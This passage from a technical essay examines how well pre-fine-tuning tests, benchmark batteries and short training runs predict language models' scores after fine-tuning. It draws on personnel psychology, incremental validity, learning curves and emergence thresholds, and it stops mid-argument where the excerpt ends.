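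Generated problems don't prevent this kind of contamination. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions in their training prompts with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set form. With random rewards, the score on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, scores stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. A model that improves without training on any real problems has probably learned to use an existing ability more consistently, perhaps by reasoning step by step or finishing its answers properly.

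Whether better formatting counts as contamination depends on what is being forecast. It should count toward a forecast of how useful a model will be after fine-tuning, because users benefit from it, but not toward a forecast of whether the model can learn new mathematics.

### Unequal practice

Employers sometimes measure job performance by records of output, such as production or sales. In *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, Gottfredson (1991) notes the common criticism that these records also reflect working conditions outside the worker's control. A salesperson with a richer territory, for example, may outsell a more skilled colleague.

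Similarly, models differ in how much they have been trained on tasks like the one being tested. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues named this problem in their 2024 paper *Training on the Test Task*. As Zhang and colleagues summarize it, differences in the amount of test-like training data distort comparisons between models, and an otherwise weaker model may score higher because it was trained on more of it. This can happen even if no test questions leaked, so new questions don't solve the problem. A model trained on thousands of old competition problems will also do better on this year's.

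Practice may also help explain the experiments with random rewards. The OLMo-2 checkpoint that gained 13.7 points had just begun mid-training, a late stage in which developers add high-quality and task-focused text. The first 5 billion tokens of mid-training had raised the model's starting score from 2.5 to 13.5 percent. The checkpoint from just before mid-training gained only 0.6 points on average from random rewards on its own attempts. Shao and colleagues similarly suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw many worked solutions in code during pre-training.

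How practice affects a validity coefficient depends on which scores it inflates. If weak models have practiced for the test and all models then get thorough fine-tuning on the outcome task, the practice inflates only the predictor, and the correlation falls as in the last row of the five-model example. If the fine-tuning is too brief to erase the head start, the practice inflates both scores and may make the test look more predictive than it is.

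The remedy is to give every model the same preparation before measuring the outcome, as Zhang and colleagues did. This takes many training runs (4,392 in their study) and a separate training set for each benchmark.

Equal preparation doesn't remove memorized test answers from a model, so researchers must also check for leaks. Five passes through at most 50,000 examples may be too little to offset practice on billions of tokens. Researchers also can't apply equal preparation to outcomes that others have already produced, such as those of the released chat models in the study by Li and colleagues.

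## Incremental validity: how many tests are worth adding

Once the outcome measures the right ability, a forecaster has to decide how many tests to give each model before fine-tuning. A test that predicts well on its own may add nothing if the other tests already provide the same information. Psychologists call the improvement in prediction from adding a test its incremental validity.

The psychologist Lee Sechrest proposed incremental validity in 1963. According to Hunsley and Meyer, in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, Sechrest thought that beating chance was too low a standard for a new test. He thought a test should improve on forecasts from information that psychologists collect anyway, such as a brief case history, simple biographical data and a short interview, and ideally on simpler and cheaper tests too. For a language model, the information already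 available includes its size, the computation used to pre-train it and its published benchmark scores.

### What a second test adds

Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of two tests with the outcome, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. The best weighted sum of the two tests then has

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Subtracting r₁², the figure for the first test alone, leaves the gain from the second:

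gain in R² = (r₂ − r₁r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²)

If the second test predicted the outcome only through what it shares with the first, its correlation with the outcome would be r₁r₁₂. Adding the second test improves the prediction only if its actual correlation differs from that product.

Suppose the first test correlates at 0.8 with scores after fine-tuning and the second at 0.75. Predictions from the first test alone have an R² of 0.64, and their errors are 60 percent as large as those from guessing the average score for every model.

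| Correlation between the tests | R² with both | Gain in R² | Errors compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.645 | 0.005 | 60 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.803 | 0.163 | 44 percent |

The second test has the same validity in both rows, so a developer can't decide whether to add it from a study that reports only its validity.

The available samples are also too small to detect a gain of 0.005. With 20 models, even a useless second test would raise R² by about 0.02 on average, because its weight is chosen to fit those 20 models. When all k tests are useless, fitting them to n models still produces an average R² of k/(n − 1), which is 0.33 for five tests and 16 models.

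A test that has no correlation with the outcome can still improve a forecast, in which case psychologists call it a suppressor. Suppose base models' scores on a mathematics benchmark depend partly on whether they follow the answer format, and fine-tuning then teaches the format to all of them. A separate test of format-following would not predict the final scores, but it would show how much to discount each benchmark score. If the benchmark correlates at 0.8 with the outcome and at 0.5 with the format test, adding the format test raises R² from 0.64 to 0.85.

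### The measurement-error trap

A second test can improve a forecast without measuring anything new. Suppose two tests measure the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.8, and the ability correlates at 0.9 with the outcome. Each test then correlates at 0.9 × √0.8, or 0.805, with the outcome, and the two tests correlate at 0.8 with each other. One test gives an R² of 0.65, and both give 0.72. The gain of 0.07 comes only from averaging two noisy measurements, which removes some of the noise. In a study of 20 models, this gain would be statistically significant about half the time.

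*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and the correlation between them disappears if a researcher controls for the recorded temperature. But if the researcher instead controls for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of 0.33 remains, and ice cream sales seem to predict deaths beyond the effect of heat. In 10,000 simulations, the researcher would have drawn this false conclusion 92 percent of the time.

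Larger samples make the problem worse, because they make even a small spurious gain statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 people, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, the false conclusion appears 25 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. Studies of language models have far smaller samples, but their correlations are often so high that the same error can occur.

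Hunsley and Meyer point out that a gain from better reliability is useful to someone who only wants accurate forecasts, but irrelevant to someone asking whether the new test measures something different. Even if accurate forecasts are the only goal, there may be an easier way to get the same gain. In the example, doubling the number of questions in the first test would raise its reliability from 0.8 to 0.89, by the Spearman–Brown formula, and its R² to 0.72, the same R² that the second test achieved. A fair trial therefore compares a new test with a longer version of the old one.

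Another check is to divide the correlation between the tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Here that gives 0.8/0.8, or 1, so apart from noise the tests are identical. Westfall and Yarkoni prefer structural equation models, which estimate the underlying abilities and the measurement error together. They compared these models with ordinary regression on data from 604 people who had filled in two personality questionnaires. Three supposedly identical traits appear in both questionnaires. The two versions of a trait often appeared to contribute separately to predicting behavior under ordinary regression, but almost never under structural equation models. If a test's reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni advise repeating the analysis with a range of plausible values.

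### What extra tests add in hiring

In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) treated general mental ability, which has a validity of 0.51, as the test an employer would use first, and calculated how much each other test added. The last column below gives the correlation for ability and the added test together.

| Added test | Validity alone | Correlation with ability | Validity of the pair |
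|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Biographical questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Integrity tests, which cover behavior such as theft or drinking at work, add the most to a test of ability. Three of the other tests have higher validity, but integrity tests add more because they are unrelated to ability. Validity is an even poorer guide to what a test adds when predicting performance in training programs, which is closer to fine-tuning. Integrity tests and coworkers' ratings have similar validity there (0.38 and 0.36), but adding integrity tests to ability raises the correlation by 0.11, while adding the ratings raises it by only 0.01 because they correlate at about 0.5 with ability.

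These figures include the corrections for range restriction that Sackett and colleagues later criticized. Their revision changed the incremental value of ability tests even more than the tests' validity. They considered a battery of six tests: ability, biographical questionnaires, conscientiousness, structured interviews, integrity and judgments about work situations. With the older figures, leaving out ability lowered the battery's validity from 0.66 to 0.46. With the revised figures, leaving it out lowered validity only from 0.61 to 0.56. Ability's weight dropped from the largest of the six to the fourth largest.

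The estimated validity of the whole battery therefore fell by only 0.05 in the revision, although the estimate for ability tests alone fell by 0.20. Other tests could supply most of what ability tests had seemed to contribute. An estimate of a test's incremental validity depends on the estimates for every other test in the battery, so an error in one of them can make another test look essential or worthless.

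Sackett and colleagues still consider ability the best available predictor of success in long training programs, but they note that nobody has yet re-examined that evidence for the same mistake in the corrections. The hiring research is therefore least settled on how well tests predict success in training, which is the question that most resembles fine-tuning.

A related dispute concerns whether narrow abilities, such as verbal or mechanical skill, improve forecasts based on general ability, or g. *Predicting Training Success: Not Much More Than g*, a 1991 study of US Air Force training by Malcolm Ree and James Earles, found that they added little. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* describes how later researchers reopened the question. Murphy argued in 2017 that it was premature to dismiss narrow abilities, and in 2024 Briet and colleagues reported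 larger gains in prediction when the ability matched the outcome. For models, a programming test might likewise add little to a forecast of average performance across many tasks but a good deal to a forecast of programming performance.

### How many abilities benchmarks measure

Language models seem to have something like general ability, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) measured this overlap in 77 base models from 21 families. It applied principal component analysis to the models' scores on eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, commonsense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. Zhang and colleagues later used the same method with their 61 models.

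One component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97 percent. The first is roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, the second gives most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within each model family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of pre-training compute (R² above 0.9). Model families differ in how much performance they get from the same amount of compute.

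Ruan and colleagues used the components to forecast other results, including how well models work as agents. If E is a model's error rate on a new task and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are its component scores, the forecast has the form

ln[E/(1 − E)] = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

The logarithm lets a straight line describe scores that rise slowly, then quickly, then level off near the maximum. Error rates of 90, 50 and 10 percent become 2.2, 0 and −2.2. A researcher estimates the constants α and β from models that have already attempted the new task. Ruan and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough for many forecasts.

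The overlap among ordinary benchmarks limits how well a battery of them can predict. Suppose eight benchmarks have equal variances and equal pairwise correlations. If one component accounts for 80 percent of their variation, each pair correlates at about 0.77. If each benchmark also correlates at 0.8 with scores after some fine-tuning, k benchmarks together predict those scores with an R² of 0.64k/[1 + 0.77(k − 1)].

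| Benchmarks in the battery | R² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 0.83 |

Going from one benchmark to eight adds 0.16. A single test with a validity of only 0.4 would add as much if it were uncorrelated with the first benchmark. Someone building a battery should therefore look for tests that predict the outcome but correlate weakly with the tests already in use. A weak correlation isn't enough by itself, since a very noisy test correlates weakly with everything.

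The 97 percent figure describes variation in benchmark scores before fine-tuning, so it does not show that three tests can predict every outcome. A component that accounts for little of that variation may matter a great deal for a particular outcome, as the small programming component could if fine-tuning teaches models to program. The eight benchmarks may also fail to measure an ability that fine-tuning depends on, in which case no component would reflect it.

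The largest component may also be little more than a measure of size. Kearns argues that the factor models psychologists use for human abilities allow for measurement error but ignore the size of the language model, so the main "ability" they find largely reflects size. Kearns also criticizes the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues, which include the link between computation and performance but ignore measurement error, and whose components fit the peculiarities of the chosen benchmarks.

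Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences a set of abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, with some error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores, this approach removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than the factor models, after adjusting for the complexity of each statistical model. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' approach.

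A model's size is usually public, so a test has incremental validity only if it improves on a prediction from size alone. In the earlier example, a test and an outcome correlated at 0.90 (0.9025 before rounding) only because each correlated at 0.95 with size. The numerator in the formula for the gain beyond size is then (0.9025 − 0.95 × 0.95)², which is zero, so the test adds nothing. Similarly, a test could predict the single component that Zhang and colleagues found after equal fine-tuning without improving on a prediction from the amount of pre-training computation.

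### Shorter benchmarks

Questions within a benchmark also overlap, so researchers can shorten it. According to Ruan and colleagues, Perlitz et al. and Polo et al. found strong correlations between different samples of a benchmark's questions and used these correlations to design more efficient tests.

Cutting questions reduces reliability, but slowly at first. If a benchmark of 1,000 questions has a reliability of 0.98, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.83 for a 100-question version. If the full version correlates at 0.8 with the outcome, the short version would correlate at about 0.74. The developer could use the computation saved to run nine short tests of other abilities, which may well add more predictive power than the cut removed.

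Whether a short version of a test will work for stronger models depends on how the tester chooses the questions. Random sampling works for any model, and its margin of error depends only on the number of questions and the model's success rate. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 percentage points for a model that solves half of them and 3 points for one that solves 90 percent.

Another method is to pick the questions that best predicted the full score among existing models, or to estimate a new model's full score from existing models with similar answers. This can be more precise than random sampling as long as new models resemble the old ones. If every existing model that is good at geometry is also good at number theory, the short version of the benchmark might keep only geometry questions. It would then overestimate the full score of a later model trained heavily on geometry alone.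 The short version may also consist mainly of questions that separated average models from weak ones. Two much stronger models could then both answer nearly all of them correctly, even if they differ by ten points on the full benchmark.

These failures are most likely for the newest and most capable models, the ones for which a developer most needs the result. A developer can run the full benchmark on each new model that scores higher than any used to design the short version, and redesign the short version if the results disagree.

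### Combining predictors of fine-tuned scores

The formula for R² assumes that each test has the best possible weight. In practice, people often average the scores or require a minimum score on each test. According to *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017), adding a second hiring test under these simpler methods can fail to improve validity and can even lower it.

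With equal weights, two tests have a combined validity of

(r₁ + r₂) / √[2(1 + r₁₂)]

If two tests correlate at 0.8 and 0.3 with the outcome and at 0.5 with each other, averaging them gives a validity of 0.64, compared with 0.80 for the stronger test alone. The best weights would give 0.81. When two tests correlate at 0.5, averaging helps only if the weaker one has at least 73 percent of the stronger one's validity.

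Zeng and colleagues ran into this problem with their 50 variants of a small model. The average of all five predictors picked the better variant in only 56 to 62 percent of pairs, while the few-shot score for answering with documents did so in 70 to 77 percent. The average included ordinary perplexity, which usually picked the worse variant.

A trained classifier can make use of a predictor that is reliably wrong by learning to reverse it. Zeng and colleagues gave classifiers 20 numbers for each pair of variants: each predictor's value for both variants, plus the difference and the product of the two values. They trained the classifiers on pairs from 30 variants and tested them on pairs from the other 20, then repeated this with 20 random splits. The table gives the average percentage of test pairs for which each method picked the better variant.

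| Method | Commonsense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot score, with documents | 68.7 | 72.4 | 68.3 |
| Average of all five predictors | 61.2 | 58.5 | 54.0 |
| Logistic regression | 73.8 | 68.8 | 62.4 |
| Neural network | 77.8 | 69.1 | 67.3 |
| Decision trees | 75.3 | 72.7 | 75.3 |

The classifier built from decision trees raised accuracy from 69 to 75 percent on commonsense tasks but hardly improved it on answering questions with documents. Its accuracy also varied by four to six points from one data split to another. The other two classifiers did worse than the few-shot score alone on two of the three tasks. Extra predictors therefore helped only when a suitable classifier combined them, and the researchers compared the three classifiers on the same data they used to report the results.

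The classifier was most accurate where the choice mattered most. It was right about 90 percent of the time for the fifth of pairs with the largest differences after fine-tuning, but only about half the time, no better than guessing, for the fifth with the smallest. When Zeng and colleagues used it to rank the variants, the best one was always among the top seven or eight. A team could use the classifier to make a shortlist, then fine-tune the shortlisted variants and compare the results.

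Even these held-out figures may be too favorable. Variants 46 and 49 have identical published scores on all five predictors and all three outcomes, and so do variants 47 and 50. About half of random splits will put one member of such a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. This affects only four of the 50 variants, but most training objectives appear in five variants that differ only in learning rate, so the classifier will usually have been trained on close relatives of the variants it is tested on.

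The classifier may even have learned to recognize the training objectives. Zeng and colleagues recorded the inverse of each perplexity, so higher values are better. For predicting missing stretches of text, this figure was 0.08 to 0.11 for variants trained only on next-token prediction and 0.15 to 0.18 for variants trained on a mixture of objectives called UL2. A classifier could use that gap to identify a variant's objective, then predict its performance from that of other variants trained the same way. Leaving every variant with a given objective out of the classifier's training data would test whether the predictors work for a kind of model it wasn't trained on.

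### The baseline and the held-out check

The same data show why a new test should be compared with a strong baseline. Thirty-five of the 50 variants form a grid of seven training objectives and five learning rates, which gives 490 pairs of variants with different learning rates. In 87 percent of those pairs, the variant with the higher learning rate was better at answering with documents after fine-tuning. The few-shot score for the same task picked the better variant in 81 percent of them.

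A developer knows the learning rate without running any test. The few-shot score still seems to add information, because it was right in 70 percent of the 105 pairs with equal learning rates, but it adds less than its overall accuracy suggests. The learning rate would be a poor predictor in general, because training fails if the rate is too high, and nobody could have been sure beforehand which of the five rates would work best. But it is a reasonable baseline for this experiment, as the number of training steps is for checkpoints from one training run.

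For models from different developers, a sensible baseline would combine pre-training computation (or size, where the computation is unknown), the average score on public benchmarks, and the score on the target task with a few worked examples in the prompt. This last score measures what the model can already do, which Cronbach and Furby advise including when predicting final scores. If the proposed test measures nearly the same ability as one of the baseline tests, the baseline should use a longer version of that existing test. Otherwise, the proposed test could seem to add new information when it only makes the measurement of that ability more reliable.

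The check should use models that were not used to choose the tests or set their weights. A researcher would fix the tests in advance, fit the weights on all model families but one, and forecast the fine-tuned scores of the family left out. Doing this for each family, both with and without the new test, gives two sets of errors to compare. Leaving out one model at a time would be easier, but its close relatives would remain in the data and make the forecast look more accurate than it is.

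Running another test usually takes little compute, as with RuDE, the test by Li and colleagues. The number of independent model families limits the size of a battery, because every added test needs another weight, and a researcher has to estimate all the weights from the same few families. With six families, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, each fit would use only five, and the three baseline measures already use up much of that information. A new test that reduces the average error by half a point but increases the error in three of the six families should stay out of the battery.

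## Short training runs used as tests

A base model may fail a test because it can't learn the task or because nobody has trained it on the task yet. If it fails every question in a battery, adding more questions won't show which reason applies. A tester can instead train the model briefly and measure how much it improves.

Some employers use short training sessions to test job applicants. In a trainability test, an instructor teaches an applicant a small part of the job, such as cutting a wood joint, in a fixed way. The applicant then does it alone while the instructor counts mistakes. This suits applicants with no experience, who would all fail an ordinary work-sample test.

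Robertson and Downs pooled the studies of trainability tests in 1989. QIC-WD, an American center that studies the child welfare workforce, cites their work in its summary of research on work samples and reports that these tests strongly predict success in training. A test's correlation with job performance usually shrinks over time, perhaps because people change or because experienced workers use different abilities from beginners. Similarly, a brief fine-tuning run should predict a longer run of the same kind better than it predicts a later run with other data and methods.

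Schools have a related method called dynamic assessment, in which the examiner teaches or gives hints during the test and scores how the child responds. *Examining the Predictive Validity of a Dynamic Assessment of Decoding* describes a study of 134 first-graders who were behind in reading and received 14 weeks of small-group tutoring. During the test, an examiner taught them to read made-up words, from ones like "vop" to "vope" and "vopping". A child who read five of six new words correctly moved to the next stage, and one who didn't got more explicit teaching. The researchers wanted to know whether the results would predict progress during the tutoring, just as a developer might want to predict how a model will respond to fine-tuning.

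Dynamic assessment does seem to improve forecasts, though the size of the improvement varies widely. *Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development* (Dixon, Oxley and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a 2008 review of 24 studies by Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs. In that review, dynamic and ordinary tests correlated about equally with later achievement, but adding the dynamic test still improved the forecast. The 2022 paper's own review of 18 studies found that dynamic tests accounted for a further 1 to 21 percent of the variance in how accurately children learned to read words. If ordinary tests already accounted for half the variance, an extra 1 percent would barely reduce the errors, while an extra 21 percent would cut them from 71 to 54 percent of the errors made by guessing the average.

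The case for dynamic assessment is strongest when ordinary tests produce a floor effect, where nearly everyone scores close to zero. This often happens when children take reading tests before anyone has taught them to read. The advantage appears to fade as children get older and ordinary tests begin to show differences between them. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, are more skeptical about using the method for prediction and think it is mainly useful for guiding teaching.

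### A standard dose of fine-tuning

*No Second Run* uses a test of this kind called "Tiny-SFT", which gives copies of the developers' checkpoints a brief SFT on the same 6.33 billion tokens of worked examples. Mathematics, science and code each make up about 32 percent of the tokens, and instruction-following makes up the other 5 percent. The developers checked the recipe by applying it to Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B base model. The result beat Alibaba's own finished version on 10 of 13 benchmarks, so even this small amount of training brings out much of what a base model can do.

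The developers wanted to know whether more pre-training was still worthwhile. Between 270,000 and 345,000 steps, the average score before SFT went from 65.26 to 65.21, while the average after SFT rose from 71.86 to 72.93. If they had looked only at the scores before SFT, they would have had reason to stop about 2.5 trillion tokens early. The same pattern had appeared earlier in the run, in the group of six checkpoints whose order changed so much after SFT.

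The two averages come from different benchmarks, so the second figure may have been more informative because the benchmarks used after SFT are more sensitive to late improvements, rather than because of the fine-tuning. Testing the untuned checkpoints on those same benchmarks, with a few worked examples in the prompt, would help separate the two explanations.

The developers also applied the same SFT to six base models of similar size, including their own, 801-30B-A3B, to compare models as well as checkpoints. The table shows average scores in percent. The general benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, science and instruction-following. The specialized ones cover long documents, factual knowledge and learning from material in the prompt.

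| Base model | Before SFT | General benchmarks after SFT | Specialized benchmarks after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.67 | 83.76 | 20.54 |
| 801-30B-A3B | 73.13 | 81.34 | 28.70 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 73.07 | 79.88 | 10.54 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 68.49 | 78.82 | 13.48 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.16 | 78.27 | 11.36 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 55.73 | 63.48 | 10.72 |

On the general benchmarks, the six models finished in the same order in which they started, so the short runs would not have changed a company's choice of starting model for general use. On the specialized benchmarks, the rank correlation between starting and final scores was only 0.6, and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning fell from third place to last. The short runs added information here, but a better battery of tests might have supplied some of it. Much of the difference is in factual knowledge, which a tester can check in a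 base model without fine-tuning.

### Learning curves

A single score after a short run doesn't show how fast the model was improving. *No Second Run* therefore also tests each model at several points during fine-tuning and fits a straight line to its scores against the logarithm of the amount of data:

s(N) = b + k·log₁₀(N/N₀)

- N is the amount of fine-tuning data so far.
- N₀ is the amount at the first test.
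- b, the intercept, is the fitted score at that first test.
- k, the slope, is the number of points gained each time the data increases tenfold.

Rearranging the formula gives the data needed to reach a target score s*:

N* = N₀·10^((s* − b)/k)

Suppose a developer first tests two models after 100 examples. Model A has an intercept of 40 and a slope of 5, and model B has an intercept of 30 and a slope of 10.

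| Fine-tuning examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 55 | 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 70 |

Model A starts 10 points ahead, but Model B gains 5 points more than A with each tenfold increase in examples, so B catches up after two such increases, at 10,000 examples. A needs less data to reach 45 points (1,000 examples, against about 3,200 for B), but ten times as much to reach 60. A developer who compared the models only at 1,000 examples would choose A, which is the wrong choice for anyone with 100,000.

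The slopes would show this, but noise makes them hard to measure in a short run. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer tests each model only at 100 and 1,000 examples. Extending the line to 100,000 examples raises the error to 2 × √(3² + 2²), or about 7 points per model, and to about 10 points for the difference between them. Model B's true lead at 100,000 examples is only 5 points, so the developer would pick the right model about 69 percent of the time. Averaging four runs per model would raise that to about 84 percent.

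Two models' learning curves can cross in real training runs. On BFCL, a benchmark of how well models call software tools, 801-30B-A3B scored 31.32 after 55 training steps, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.04. But 801-30B-A3B had a fitted slope of 8.62 points per tenfold increase in steps, compared with 3.33 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. From step 697 on, 801-30B-A3B was ahead at every step where both were tested, and it finished at 48.65 against 46.26.

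This example shows that the ranking can change, but not that anyone could have predicted when. The developers fitted the slopes to the whole run, including the part after the crossing. Even with those slopes, drawing the lines from the two scores at step 55 would put the crossing near step 2,450, more than three times the actual step number. To test the method as a forecast, a researcher would have to fit the lines to the early scores alone and compare those lines with the later scores.

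A short run can also have a floor effect. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored zero on each of the first three tests, up to step 120. Its slope at that point would have been zero, so the formula would have predicted that the model would never improve, but it had reached 8.76 percent by step 1,922.

801-30B-A3B scored 26.95 percent on SWE-bench Pro after 30 steps and 43.37 percent by step 1,922. Its pre-training data included a large collection of records of agents solving software tasks, which probably explains part of its advantage. It may not improve as quickly on other kinds of task.

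### Models that score at chance

Floor effects matter most for abilities that no current model shows. On some tasks, models score at chance until they reach a certain level of pre-training and then begin to improve, a pattern researchers call emergence. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning on the task moves this point toward weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further.

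They measured a model's level by its pre-training loss, which is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, so lower is again better. The unit is the nat. Their formula keeps the score flat until the loss L falls below a threshold E, then raises it in a straight line:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the score at chance and A is how fast scores rise past the threshold. The threshold depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

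E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C differ by task, and researchers estimate them by fine-tuning models of various strengths on various amounts of data. To predict when models will succeed with prompting alone, Snell and colleagues then set D to the number of worked examples in the prompt.

Suppose that for some task k is 0.05, α is 1 and C is 1.70, with natural logarithms. With five examples in the prompt, E is 1.78, so two models with losses of 2.0 and 2.2 would both score at chance. But solving for D shows that the first would start to improve after about 400 fine-tuning examples and the second after about 22,000.

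When a model scores at chance on a prompted test, the score can't show how much fine-tuning data the model would need to learn the task. Fine-tuning it on a few hundred examples gives some indication, and repeating this with more data gives a better one. If the model still scores at chance after every run, the tester knows only that it needs more data than the largest run used.

Snell and colleagues tested the formula on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which scored at or near chance when prompted, and checked its predictions against the larger models. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one on all four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, grade-school mathematics, commonsense and grammar.

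They then left out the strongest of the small checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could predict. The table compares the pre-training compute of the first model above the threshold with that of the strongest model in the fit.

| Benchmark | How far ahead, in pre-training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
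| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These figures are somewhat favorable because each uses the earliest successful prediction. On GSM8K, a later prediction that used more data slightly missed the 0.1-nat limit. Three of the small GSM8K checkpoints had also already passed the threshold, as measured with the larger models. They scored below 3 percent, and always giving the most common answer in the training set would score 2.6 percent, so nobody could have recognized this progress at the time.

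A limit of 0.1 nats is also less strict than it sounds, because for large models a small error in the loss can mean a large error in size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16 percent. They predicted that LLaMA 2 would begin to succeed at a loss about 0.15 nats lower than that of its 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the prediction because they had no larger LLaMA 2 model.

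The method also predicts only where improvement begins. The straight line past the threshold wasn't designed to forecast how high the score will go, which a developer worried about a dangerous ability needs to know. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning moves the threshold by eliciting an ability or by speeding up the learning of a new one. They warn that the formula may not transfer to models with a different design or those trained by distillation (learning from a stronger model's outputs). It may also work less well for agents, whose tasks combine many skills.

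### Predicting a run from its first steps

The same approach can help someone who has already chosen a model decide which data and settings to train it with. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of a full fine-tuning run from 24 measurements. Fourteen describe the data, including its size, the share of near-duplicates and how well a reference model predicts it. The other ten come from the first 100 steps of training and include how quickly and steadily the loss falls and how large the updates are. A set of decision trees, fitted to earlier runs, turns these measurements into a predicted score.

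They did more than 1,300 runs with one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured each result on MMLU, usually averaging over three seeds. The table gives the typical error on 370 runs they kept out of the fit.

| Basis of the prediction | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| Extending the probe's loss curve in a straight line | 7.43 |
| The 14 data measurements | 3.50 |
| The 10 probe measurements | 3.38 |
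| How fast the loss falls during the probe | 3.33 |
| Scores of smaller models, with some data measurements | 2.11 |
| All 24 measurements | 1.47 |

The data and probe measurements each clearly improve predictions made with the other. Using both gives an error of 1.47 points, whereas averaging two equally good but noisy measures of the same thing, with independent errors, would have given about 2.4. When the probe was used alone, the speed at which the loss fell predicted slightly better than all ten probe measurements together.

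The forecasts correlate at 0.99 with the results, partly because the results varied widely. The published errors and R² figures imply that the results had a standard deviation of about 17 points, and more than half the runs ended below 50 percent. One run scored only 20.2 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing on a test with four options per question. Luo and colleagues raised that score to 48.7 percent by lowering the learning rate, changing other training settings and cleaning the data. Many of the runs probably made a capable model worse, so TuneAhead may be predicting damage as much as learning.

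Someone choosing only among good runs would be comparing a narrower range of scores. If those scores had a standard deviation of 3 points and the error stayed at 1.47, R² would be 1 − (1.47/3)², or 0.76, which is still useful. A method with an error of 3.33 would do worse than guessing the average.

Rare high scores were harder to identify. With a threshold of 55 percent, screening by predicted score kept 94.5 percent of the runs that actually passed. With a threshold of 70 percent, which only 2.9 percent of runs passed, it kept 84 percent. At that higher threshold, it selected 8.8 percent of all runs, so fewer than a third of the selected runs had passed. A company trying to save computation can accept these errors, but a developer worried about a run that makes a model dangerous would want far fewer misses.

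Every run in TuneAhead's main experiment starts from the same weights, so the experiment can't show which of two models would learn more. Luo and colleagues fitted a new predictor for each of the other models they tested. The typical error was 5.02 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 400 runs, and 3.75 points for Qwen2-0.5B, with 450. A developer with a new model would need to do at least some full runs before relying on the method. The developer would also have to guess what data other people will use, because the forecast needs measurements of that data.

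### The cost of a short run compared with a battery

The probe takes about eight minutes, which on one GPU is roughly 4 percent of the three GPU-hours a full run takes. Doubling the probe to 200 steps raised the time to 12 minutes and hardly improved the predictions. Fitting the predictor takes far more compute, because it uses 1,300 full runs, or about 3,900 GPU-hours. Using that much compute makes sense for a company that constantly fine-tunes the same model.

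Tiny-SFT needs no fitted predictor, but each run takes more compute than the RuDE test, which took about six GPU-hours per model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter and token, and 801-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so training on 6.33 billion tokens requires about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations. One GPU performing 400 trillion operations a second would need about 80 hours, and real training is often slower. Testing the trained model takes additional GPU time, especially on hard mathematics, where the developers sampled 32 answers to each problem.

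How much information extra training adds depends on how much models' slopes differ. Suppose scores at the first test have a standard deviation of 5 points, slopes have a standard deviation of 2 points, and scores and slopes are unrelated. The full run uses 1,000 times as much data as the first test. Without noise, test scores correlate with the final result as follows.

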